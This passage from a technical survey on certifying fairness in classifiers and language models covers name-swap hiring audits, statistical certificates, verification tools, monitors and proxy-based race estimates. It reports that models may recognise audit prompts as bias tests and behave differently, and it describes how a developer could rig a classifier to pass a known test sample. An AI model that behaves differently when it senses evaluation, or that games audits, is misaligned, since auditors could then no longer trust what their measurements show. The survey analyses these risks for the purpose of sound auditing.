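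These are gaps in an artificial population where every application appears once with each kind of name, so any gap must come from the names. A model with no gap in this population could still have a large gap among real applicants, because their education and work history may differ between groups.

A model can also have a small gap and still violate the two-run condition in many pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of them and the black name in 443, and the difference of 510 pairs is the gap of 2.12 points. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, favouring the black name in about 2,180 and the white name in about 1,460. Every model released since 2024, including those without a significant gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs.

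Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern in nearly a million CV summaries by four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable for all groups without consistently favouring one, so comparing group rates might not reveal the instability.

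### How the question affects the answer

Earlier audits of language models contradicted one another, sometimes about the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) offers one explanation: a pair of prompts that differ only in the group is easy to recognize as a test, and models may respond with the careful behaviour they learned in training. In its tests on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side.

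Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates for the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points. Being first on the list raised a candidate by 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as much as any effect of race or gender they measured.

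When the four candidates had identical applications, the models ranked them equal every time. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the models also ranked candidates equal when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their conclusions about rankings on candidates of varying quality. Their method reliably detected artificial disparities of a quarter of a place or more, but not disparities as small as those reported for charitable aid. For hiring, additional data ruled out a penalty as large as the published one. Vohra and Ravikiran could not rule one out for lending or triage, and they warn against treating their results as a certificate of fairness.

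### What else a name changes

Names can suggest more than race and gender. Some suggest an applicant's age because they were fashionable in one decade, and others suggest a wealthy family or a foreign birthplace. Vohra and Ravikiran note that their design cannot separate race from social class, and that people rate some of the names in their collection as more foreign than others. A difference in a model's output between two names is therefore evidence that the model responds to something the names convey, which may not be the protected attribute.

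Equal treatment of names is ambiguous too. A model might not associate a particular name with any group, in which case swapping the name hardly changes the attribute as the model encodes it. It might also ignore names but respond to dialect, or to a university that mainly one group attends. A certificate for name swaps does not rule out any of these possibilities.

Using many names helps, provided the analysis counts names rather than prompts as observations. If an audit sends a million prompts but uses only five names for each group, one unusual name could produce a highly significant difference between the groups, although the audit has only ten names from which to generalize. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by first averaging the results for each name or other entity, then treating each average as one observation. More prompts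 then make each average more precise but do not add observations.

### Separating the effect of a swap from noise

Language models normally choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same CV can get a yes in one run and a no in the next. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model pick the most probable word. Gao and colleagues treat the answers at this setting as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that some providers' systems add randomness that the auditor cannot control, even at temperature zero. Some of the differing pairs in the hiring experiment may therefore be noise, but noise alone would favour each name about equally often, so it cannot explain a split of 953 to 443.

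For a random model, the condition to check is probabilistic noninterference. Suppose a model approves an application with probability p under one name and q under another. If we run each version once, the answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If a model approves an application with probability p = 0.9 under one name and q = 0.8 under another, two independent runs, one with each name, give different decisions 26% of the time. Two runs of the *same* application also differ, 18% of the time under the first name and 32% under the second. These baselines average 25%, so swapping the name adds only one percentage point. In general, the swap adds (p − q)², which is tiny when p and q are close. An auditor who compares the two approval rates directly sees the full ten-point difference.

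For longer answers, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) proposes comparing whole distributions. The auditor samples several responses to the original prompt and several to the edited one, then measures how similar the responses are. Similarities among responses to the original prompt form the baseline. If similarities between original and edited responses fall below this baseline, a permutation test shows whether chance could explain the difference. A later version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), reports an effect size along with the p-value, since even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant with enough samples.

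Repeated runs account for the model's randomness but not for its sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. Changing the gender in a text also changes its wording, so a gender swap always combines two treatments.

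They therefore compare each swap with a paraphrase that alters about the same proportion of the text. In a reanalysis of 100 medical cases with two Llama models, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no larger than that of paraphrasing. No gender edit had a significantly larger effect than its paraphrase.

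This result does not rule out interference. The paraphrase baseline tests whether a model is *especially* sensitive to gender, but a model that responds erratically to every edit may still give a woman a different diagnosis from a man with the same symptoms. Yang and colleagues note that paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which makes their test conservative.

They also confirmed that counting changed answers misses real effects. They gave the model Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. But the model usually gave one profession such a high probability that its answer stayed the same, and the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

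### Certificates from random prompts

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, offer a statistical guarantee that needs no access to the model's internals. They start from a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to complete a sentence about an engineer, who is a man in one and a woman in the other. They draw a random prefix, put it in front of every prompt in the set, and collect one response to each. An automatic detector then labels the set of responses as biased or unbiased. The certificate bounds the probability that the responses are unbiased for a random prefix from the chosen distribution.

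The bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which turns a number of successes in n independent trials into an interval that contains the true probability with a given confidence. Chaudhary and colleagues use 50 trials and 95% confidence. If all n trials are unbiased, the lower bound is

0.025^(1/n),

which is 0.93 for n = 50. No model can get a better certificate from 50 trials, however fair it is. A lower bound of 99% takes at least 368 trials without a single biased result, and one of 99.9% takes about 3,700.

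They certified nine models on 250 sentences about professions, with gender as the attribute. With prefixes of random words, the average bounds were about 0.92 to 1 for every model. With prefixes that combined known techniques for bypassing safety training, the bounds were still 0.92 to 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.80 to 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.22 to 0.42 for Mistral-7B. Without any prefix, at least 99% of the responses from every model were unbiased, so the results depended largely on the choice of distribution. None of these distributions represents job applications, so an employer who wanted a certificate for hiring would have to specify a distribution of CVs and sample from it.

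The certificate also depends on the detector. The gender detector matched human judgement in 76% of cases, and refusals to answer counted as unbiased. The detector receives only one response for each group, so it cannot be used to distinguish bias from chance.

Rare bias is hard to prove or rule out. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, for harmful responses in general, that when none appears in the sample, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on their probability is zero. The auditor then knows that harmful responses are uncommon but not whether they ever occur.

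*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such specifications, which can express the same check on pairs of prompts. Its example uses 1,000 trials, which raises the best possible lower bound to 99.6%. A Lumos program can also call a tool that bounds the probability of a type of response to each prompt, so the auditor does not have to rely on one sampled answer. The paper applies this tool to leaks of private email information, because the tool requires that any response that starts with a violation count as a violation as a whole. Bias that appears only when one compares two responses does not meet this requirement. For a one-word hiring decision, an auditor does not need such a tool if the developer discloses the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" under each name.

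## Certifying group rates from a population model or a sample

Two runs cannot refute demographic parity, so an auditor who wants to certify it directly needs an explicit population model or a random sample of people, as well as the classifier. The auditor can calculate each group's approval rate from the model or estimate it from the sample. Both methods require knowing which group each person belongs to.

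### Measuring regions of a population

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) represents the population model as a program that randomly generates a job applicant. In the paper's example, the program draws an ethnicity, a college ranking and years of experience, then adds 5 to the ranking of minority applicants to model their tendency to attend lower-ranked colleges. A second program uses the ranking and experience, but not ethnicity, to decide whom to hire.

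Their tool, FairSquare, translates both programs into one logical formula. With three random draws, each event, such as "a minority applicant gets the job", corresponds to a region of three-dimensional space. The probability of the event is the region's weighted volume, in which likely draws count for more than unlikely ones. Computing such volumes exactly is hard. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) points out that even for a convex shape with flat sides, the problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For a box, however, the calculation is simple, because the draws are independent:

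Pr[box] = Pr[first draw in range] · Pr[second draw in range] · Pr[third draw in range].

FairSquare uses the solver Z3 to find non-overlapping boxes that lie entirely inside the region. Their total probability is a lower bound on the probability of the event. Doing the same for the rest of the space gives an upper bound. FairSquare keeps adding boxes until the bounds determine whether the minority's hiring rate, divided by the majority's, exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. In the example, the ratio was below 0.9 but rose above it when Albarghouthi and colleagues gave experience five times as much weight.

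In the small hiring network, interview scores range from 1 to 5 and experience goes up to five years. Suppose all 30 combinations are equally common among women and among men. Everyone with a score of 4 or 5 gets the job, so both hiring rates are at least 40%. Showing that everyone with a score of 3 is also hired raises this bound to 60%, so the men's rate divided by the women's must lie between 0.6 and 1.67. Further splits give the exact rates, 28/30 for women and 22/30 for men. Their ratio is 0.79, just below a threshold of 0.8. If only 10% of each group scored 1 or 2, the first few boxes would be enough to prove that both rates are at least 90%, which makes the ratio at least 0.9. The network violates noninterference in both cases, but the people it treats differently are rare in the second population.

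Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 39 problems, each pairing one of 13 small classifiers with one of three population models. The largest neural network had only two hidden units. With a threshold of 0.85 and time limits of 15 minutes, FairSquare solved 32 of the problems, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) replaces the solver with the faster interval methods that other tools use to prove noninterference. Its algorithm starts with one box that contains every possible person and bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of approval. In each round it takes the most probable boxes and bounds the network's output on them. If these bounds show that everyone in a box is approved, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If they show that everyone is refused, it subtracts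 the box's probability from the upper bound. Otherwise it splits the box. Some boxes around the cut-off may always remain undecided, but their total probability shrinks as the algorithm splits them. Under mild conditions, the algorithm eventually reaches a verdict unless the ratio equals the threshold exactly.

On the FairSquare problems that both tools solved, the new algorithm's median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44 seconds. Boetius and colleagues also compared the algorithm with SpaceScanner, an exact method that divides the input space into more general shapes with flat sides. On a collision-avoidance network for drones, with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, the new algorithm averaged 21 seconds per problem, while SpaceScanner averaged 33 minutes.

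They then built a harder test from US census data, in which networks with ten hidden neurons predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With seven features, the algorithm checked parity between men and women in less than 30 minutes. With eight features, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, it did not finish within an hour. The size of the network mattered less, and with four features, even 10,000 neurons hardly changed the running time.

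### How the population model can change the verdict

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel) translates the classifier into a logical formula instead of a region. Each feature becomes a true-or-false variable with a given probability of being true, and a stochastic satisfiability solver computes the probability that the formula is true.

Their example is a decision tree for health insurance. It accepts people with a fitness of at least 0.61 if their income is at least 0.29, and less fit people if their income is at least 0.69. The tree doesn't use age. If F, I and J stand for passing these three tests in the order given, the acceptance rate is

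Pr[F] · Pr[I] + (1 − Pr[F]) · Pr[J].

The result depends on whether the population model lets fitness and income vary with age:

| Population model | Group | Pr[F] | Pr[I] | Pr[J] | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features independent of age | both | 41% | 93% | 9% | 43% |
| Features depend on age | under 40 | 82% | 88% | 1% | 72% |
| Features depend on age | 40 and over | 1% | 99% | 18% | 19% |

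(Ghosh and colleagues print 0.18 for the last rate, but their probabilities give 0.188.) The first model gives a certificate of exact parity, as Teuber and Beckert's Lemma 1 implies for any classifier that ignores the attribute. In the second model, the older group's rate is about a quarter of the younger group's.

The FairSquare experiments show the same pattern. Every verdict FairSquare reached with independent features was "fair". When Albarghouthi and colleagues used population models with correlated features, several of the same classifiers failed the fairness check, including decision trees that never use a person's sex.

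Justicia can also search for the groups with the highest and lowest rates among all combinations of protected attributes, without solving a separate problem for each combination. The basic version of this search uses the same feature probabilities for every group, so it cannot find disparities that arise only through proxies.

FVGM, a later tool by the same researchers, handles correlations better but works only for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. In *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, Ghosh, Basu and Meel represent the population as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which features depend on which, with a probability for each dependence. FVGM goes through the features one at a time and records only how many points an applicant still needs to reach the cut-off. Many combinations of earlier features leave the same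 number, so FVGM calculates the probability of getting those points once for all of them. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of features and the size of the weights rather than the number of combinations.

In one example, an applicant gets one point each for the protected attribute P and the features Q and R, and loses a point for S. Approval requires two points. If the features are independent, the approval rate is 55% for people with P and 14% for people without it. When the population model includes the fact that Q is more common among people with P, the rates become 65% and 11%.

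FairSquare decides only whether the ratio of rates passes a threshold. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) describes a method that estimates the ratio itself, but its numerical integration does not guarantee a bound on the error.

### Estimating rates from a sample

An auditor with a random sample from each group can run the classifier on everyone in it and count the approvals. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed rate is likely to be from the true one. For the error to exceed ε with a probability of at most δ, it is enough to sample

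n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

people. Suppose we want to know the gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. We can allow each rate an error of 2.5 points and each estimate a 2.5% risk of failure. Setting ε and δ to 0.025 gives n = 3,506 people per group. If we need only the gap and not the two rates, we can apply the inequality directly to their difference, and 1,476 people per group are enough.

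The required sample size does not depend on the number of features or the size of the classifier, so the same 3,506 people per group are enough for a two-feature rule and for a network that classifies million-pixel photographs. An exhaustive two-run check takes more computation with every added feature, and the German tax program has more than 10²¹ possible combinations of inputs. However, an exhaustive proof is certain and holds for every population, while the sample gives 95% confidence about only one.

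Certifying a ratio requires sampling far more people when approval rates are low. If both groups have an observed approval rate of 5%, the auditor must know each rate to within about 0.56 percentage points to show that the ratio is at least 0.8. That precision requires a sample of about 71,000 people per group.

### Sampling until the answer is clear

An auditor doesn't know in advance how close the ratio is to the threshold, and so how large the sample has to be. Taking more people until the result looks conclusive is risky, because every additional look at the data is another chance for an unlucky sample to mislead. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, solve this problem with a bound that remains valid whenever the sampling stops:

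ε(δ, n) = √( ( 0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ) ) / n ).

It requires a larger sample than Hoeffding's inequality does. With δ = 0.025, estimating a group's rate to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 10,500 people per group instead of 3,506.

Their tool, VeriFair, draws people from a population model, runs the classifier on them and updates the estimated rates and their possible errors. From these it derives an error for the ratio

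Pr[approve | minority] / Pr[approve | majority] ≥ 1 − c.

VeriFair stops when the whole range of possible ratios is on one side of 1 − c. For equal opportunity, it samples only qualified people.

In one example, a program offers a job to everyone from a top-five college and everyone with more than five years of experience. Men in the population model have an average of 15 years of experience and women 10, both with a standard deviation of 5. The two groups have the same distribution of college rankings, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. The true offer rates are then 97.8% for men and 84.5% for women, a ratio of 0.86. To confirm that the ratio is above 0.8, VeriFair needs about 6,200 people per group if a 5% chance of error is allowed, and about 17,000 if the allowed chance is one in ten billion. Raising the confidence level therefore requires relatively few extra samples,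 but estimating the ratio more precisely requires many more.

VeriFair solved each of the 39 FairSquare problems in less than 200 seconds at the stricter of these two error probabilities. Bastani and colleagues also applied it to a network that recognizes drawings of dogs, using other networks to generate drawings in the style of people inside and outside the United States. The networks have about 16 million parameters in total. VeriFair used 28,000 samples and took about ten minutes. The classifier recognized foreign-style drawings about 0.59 times as often as American-style ones, so it failed the threshold of 0.85.

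VeriFair's running time rose sharply when the threshold was close to the true ratio. It took 84 hours at a threshold of 0.60 and had no answer after 96 hours at 0.59. FairSquare has the same weakness, since neither tool can decide a case where the true ratio equals the threshold.

### Small and intersecting groups

The auditor needs the required number of people from each group. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and the auditor cannot select people by group, finding 3,506 members takes a random sample of about 350,000 applicants.

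Checking intersections of groups requires an even larger sample. Two sexes, five racial categories and three age ranges form 30 groups. To keep every rate within 2.5 points and the overall risk of failure at 5%, the auditor needs ln(2 · 30/0.05) / (2 · 0.025²), or about 5,670 people per group. This is only 62% more per group than before, but the 30 groups together require about 170,000 people. If the smallest group makes up 0.5% of applicants, a random sample needs about 1.1 million people to include that many from the group. Checking equalized odds also requires each person's true label and enough people with each label in every group.

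If a group has only 800 past applicants, the auditor can run the classifier on all of them and calculate their approval rate exactly. But the auditor can use that sample to estimate the approval rate for future applicants only to within about 5.2 points, and allowing for more groups would widen that margin.

### Monitoring decisions as they arrive

VeriFair does not need a population model if it can observe real applicants as they arrive. Bastani and colleagues point out that an unfair classifier may then be in use for a while before the tool detects the problem.

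Other researchers have built monitors for this purpose. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) contrasts verification before deployment, which covers everything a system might do, with a monitor that evaluates the decisions actually made and gives statistical error bounds. This monitor can treat the classifier as a black box. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) extend RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams, with operators for conditional probabilities, so users can write conditions such as demographic parity concisely. They present monitoring as a way to establish the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

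A monitor can assess the fairness of past decisions or of the probabilities that produced them. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, compare these to the outcomes of a sequence of coin tosses and the bias of the coin. An auditor can calculate the gap between groups in past decisions exactly, but the underlying approval probabilities, which matter for the next applicants, remain uncertain, especially if they change over time. Cano and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on how the environment changes, how far ahead one wants to predict and how much confidence one needs.

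### Correcting decisions with a shield

A shield is a program that can overrule the classifier while it is in use. Earlier fairness shields did nothing until the gap was about to become too large, and then forced the next decision. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) propose a shield that intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the gap moves away from a chosen point. When A's approval rate is too high relative to B's, the shield turns some approvals in A into refusals and some refusals in B into approvals.

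Suppose the classifier approves 70% of A and 40% of B. If the shield reverses a share q of A's approvals and the same share of B's refusals, the gap becomes

0.7(1 − q) − (0.4 + 0.6q) = 0.3 − 1.3q.

This is zero when q is about 23%, which gives both groups a 54% approval rate. Cano and colleagues proved that the gap converges to a chosen target if and only if the intervention probability at that target satisfies such an equation.

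They also bounded the probability of a large gap at any given time. If the tolerated range extends 10 points to either side of the target and the groups are equally common, the bound falls to about 3% after 29,500 decisions. This guarantee applies only if the classifier's own gap is already within the tolerated range, so it doesn't cover the classifier with a gap of 30 points. If the approval probabilities change in unknown ways, no useful shield can force convergence to an exact target. Cano and colleagues proved that in a simpler setting, where each decision favours one of two parties, a sufficiently strong shield still keeps the long-run share within an interval.

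Such a shield has to read the applicant's group, so the combined system violates noninterference. The shield also ignores the rest of the application, so a well-qualified member of A can lose a loan by chance while someone in B with a weak application gets one.

### When the population changes

A certificate for group rates depends on the population, so it may no longer be correct when different people apply. In the population of two districts, for example, the rule that approves northerners with scores above 5 and southerners with scores of 5 or below gives both groups an approval rate of 50%. If scores then rise so that 70% of people in each group and district score above 5, the approval rate becomes 62% in group A and 38% in group B. The classifier still satisfies noninterference, but the groups' approval rates now differ by 24 points.

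A change in group sizes does not affect parity, because each rate is calculated within a group, but a change in the distribution of features within a group can. If these distributions shift by total variation distances of TV_A and TV_B, the gap in approval rates can change by at most TV_A + TV_B. In the example, both distances are 0.2, so the bound is 40 percentage points. An auditor can rarely show that such distances are small, so it's easier to measure the approval rates again.

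Monitoring estimates the gap between group rates continuously, but it has to drop old decisions to detect changes quickly. Suppose the gap is zero for 100,000 decisions and then jumps to 10 percentage points. After another 10,000 decisions, the average gap over the whole history is only about 0.9 points. A monitor that uses only recent decisions would detect the change sooner, but it would have less data. If the smaller group has 100 applicants a day, collecting a sample of 3,506 from that group takes five weeks.

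### When the developer knows the test

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the classifier does not depend on the sample. A developer who has the test applications could program the classifier to recognize them, approve equal shares of both groups among them, and apply Rule 1 to everyone else. The measured gap would be zero, although the real gap is 60 points. A developer can also violate the assumption unintentionally by training many classifiers and choosing the one with the smallest gap on the test set.

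The simplest remedy is to fix the classifier first and then draw a new sample that the developer has not seen. If new samples are expensive, the auditor can keep one sample secret and reuse it for a limited number of attempts. For m classifiers chosen in advance, ln(80m) / (2 · 0.025²) people per group keep the total risk at 5%. That is about 5,350 people per group for ten classifiers and 9,030 for a thousand.

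The same numbers are enough even if the developer revises the classifier after each failure, provided the auditor reveals only whether each version passed and stops at the first pass. The developer then learns from the sample only how many attempts have failed, so the whole sequence of classifiers could have been written down beforehand. This argument fails if the auditor also reports the measured gap each time.

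A certificate from a population model can be manipulated in a different way. A developer who chooses the model can assume that all features are independent of the group, and then any classifier that ignores the group attribute will pass. The auditor should therefore supply the model, or fit it to data that the developer does not control, and repeat the calculation with several plausible models.

Neither remedy prevents a developer from submitting one classifier and deploying another. Monitoring real decisions can reveal the difference, but only after the deployed classifier has decided enough cases.

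## Certification when group membership is only partly known

A two-run check doesn't require knowing anyone's real group. The auditor runs the classifier twice on the same application, changing only the group field from A to B, and the applicant can be invented. Calculating group A's approval rate, however, requires some information about who belongs to it.

Teuber and Beckert's Lemma 1 requires the group to be independent of the features, and data without group labels cannot confirm this. In the population of two districts, an auditor without these labels sees 100 northerners and 100 southerners. If half of each group lives in the north, Rule 1, which approves all northerners, approves both groups at the same rate. If all of A lives in the north and all of B in the south, the gap is 100 points. The auditor would see the same data in both cases.

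Group labels are often missing for legal reasons. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that American credit card companies and car lenders have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but aren't allowed to require applicants to state their race.

### Guessing the group from a name and an address

The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

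Pr[g | surname, address] = Pr[g | surname] · Pr[address | g] / (sum of this product over all groups).

Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A, and 80% of A but only 20% of B live in the north. A northerner with this surname belongs to A with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. For a southerner the probability is 10%. This calculation assumes that surname and address are independent within each group, which fails if, for example, relatives with the same surname live near each other.

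An auditor can use these probabilities to assign each person to a group when the probability exceeds a threshold, leaving out everyone else. Alternatively, the auditor can count each person fractionally, so that someone with a 63% probability of being in A counts as 0.63 of a member of A and 0.37 of a member of B.

In this example, two neighbourhoods have 100 people each. The richer one has 70 members of A and 30 of B, and the poorer one has 30 of A and 70 of B. The auditor knows only these proportions and uses a threshold of 50%, which assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to A and everyone else to B. The table shows A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points, under four lending policies. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues.

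| Approval in richer area (A, B) | Approval in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Estimate by assigning | Estimate by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% | 40 | 16 | 6 |

Assigning everyone in a neighbourhood to its most common group overstates the approval gap when approval varies mainly between neighbourhoods, because everyone approved in the neighbourhood where A is common is counted as a member of A. It understates the gap when approval varies mainly between groups within a neighbourhood, as in the last row, because each group's measured rate then includes people approved at the other group's rate.

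The error from weighting is simpler. Chen and colleagues proved that it depends only on how the groups fare among people with the same proxies. Weighting overstates A's advantage if B does better than A among such people, and understates it if A does better. If the groups do equally well, the estimate is correct apart from sampling error.

A proof of noninterference can help an auditor who has no group labels. A classifier that satisfies noninterference gives the same decision to everyone with the same features x, whatever their group. Weighting decisions by Pr[A | x] is therefore correct if the auditor knows this probability for the complete set of features. A surname and an address are not enough if the lender also uses credit scores, which may differ between groups in the same neighbourhood. Learning Pr[A | x] for all the features requires data from people whose group is known.

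Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications, for which lenders record race. When neighbourhood was the only proxy, assigning overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold for assigning from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Chen and colleagues warn that a lower threshold is not better in general, because its smaller error came from two opposite errors that happened to offset each other.

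### Bounds without further assumptions

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) asked what an auditor can conclude without assuming anything about how people with the same proxies fare. The auditor has one dataset with proxies and decisions and another with proxies and groups, but can't match people across the two. They proved that even infinitely many such records cannot determine the gap between groups if, for some values of the proxies, both the group and the decision remain uncertain.

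The data do limit the gap, however. For each value z of the proxies, the share of people who belong to A and get a loan must satisfy

max(0, Pr[approve | z] + Pr[A | z] − 1) ≤ Pr[A and approve | z] ≤ min(Pr[approve | z], Pr[A | z]).

Suppose two areas have 100 applicants each. In the first, 90% of applicants belong to group A and the overall approval rate is 40%. In the second, 10% belong to group A and the overall approval rate is 60%.

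| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Members of B | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Approved | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Approved members of A | 30 to 40 | 0 to 10 | 30 to 50 |
| Approved members of B | 0 to 10 | 50 to 60 | 50 to 70 |

At most 10 of the 40 approved people in the first area can belong to B, so at least 30 belong to A. In the second area, at most 10 approved people can belong to A. A's approval rate therefore lies between 30% and 50%, and B's between 50% and 70%. The two groups have 100 approvals in total, so if A has 30, B has 70, and if A has 50, B also has 50. The data are therefore consistent with any gap from 0 to 40 points. Weighting would give a single estimate of 16 points, and assigning would give 20.

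Even without group labels, such bounds can prove that parity fails. If the areas had approval rates of 30% and 70%, the gap would have to be between 20 and 60 points. Proving that a gap is small is harder. As long as both approval rates are between 10% and 90%, the range for these two areas is 40 points wide, so the bounds can never certify a gap of less than 20 points. Better proxies narrow the range. In experiments, Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for mortgage lending, using location and income as proxies for race, and narrow ranges for drug dosing, using genetic proxies.

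*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) applies the same idea to companies whose information is spread over separate, incomplete datasets. It describes how to estimate the set of all joint distributions that fit the available data and then calculate a fairness measure across that set.

### What a small labelled sample adds

In the example, the auditor is missing only two numbers: the share p of approved people in the first area who belong to B, and the share q of approved people in the second area who belong to A. If both were zero, A would have 40 approvals and B 60. Each approval that belongs to the other group changes the gap by two points, so

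gap = 0.2 + 0.8p − 1.2q.

Suppose the auditor learns the groups of 100 randomly chosen approved applicants in each area, drawn from a much larger pool with the same proportions. If 10 of the 100 in the first area belong to B and 10 of the 100 in the second belong to A, the estimated gap is 16 points. The usual normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7.5 to 24.5 points, so 200 labels narrow the range from 40 points to 17.

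Without the area data, a labelled sample of 100 people from each group would give a margin of error of about 14 points instead of 8.5.

### Race and tax audits

The largest application of these ideas is to tax audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, which does not collect data on race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

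The IRS audits only about one return in 200, so in most neighbourhoods the few audited people could all be Black or all be non-Black. As a result, assumption-free bounds didn't show which group the IRS audited more often. Elzayn and colleagues therefore combined the weighted estimate with a second estimate, the slope of a straight line fitted to the audit rate against the probability of being Black.

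They proved that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold:

- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits on average.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits on average.

In the example of two areas, the corresponding conditions are that B is approved more often than A within each area, and each group is approved more often in the second area than in the first. The weighted estimate is 16 points. The approval rate rises by 20 points as the share of B rises from 10% to 90%, so the line's slope is 20/0.8, or 25 points. If both conditions hold, the gap is between 16 and 25 points instead of between 0 and 40.

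For the tax audits, the weighted estimate was 0.81 percentage points and the slope was 1.34. Black taxpayers therefore faced audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS does not use race to select returns. Elzayn and colleagues tested the two conditions on about 2.5 million returns they had matched to North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race. They found that both conditions held for taxpayers overall, but could not confirm the second for people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. In the matched data, the true gap for this group was slightly above the supposed upper limit.

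Other methods produce a single estimate by making a stronger assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduced BIRDiE, which compares people with different surnames in similar circumstances. It assumes that surname does not help predict the outcome once a person's race, location and other recorded characteristics are known. The paper also reports that a standard BISG estimate of the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters in North Carolina was 24.1 points, when the true gap was 54.6.

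*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers the case where location affects the outcome in ways that race does not explain. One remedy is to estimate race from surnames alone, which avoids this source of error but gives less precise results.

### Proxies in insurance and recruitment

Insurance regulators have also started to consider proxies, and Colorado's draft testing rules explicitly allow them. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) examines the consequences using data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race. The researchers gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and ZIP code, and assigned each voter to their most probable racial group.

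Among people the method labelled white, 86% had described themselves as white. The match was 74% for those it labelled Black, but only 20% for a mixed category called "Others". The average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters using self-reported race, and $3.42 higher using the assigned labels.

The group labelled Black included many white people, and Xin and colleagues calculated that this mixing alone would have reduced the difference to $1.71. But the mistakes were not random, because the method tends to assign people to whichever group is most common where they live. Premiums in this dataset also depend on where people live, and this effect more than offset the reduction. After controlling for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the assigned labels still overstated the difference, giving $2.27 compared with $1.74 for self-reported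 race.

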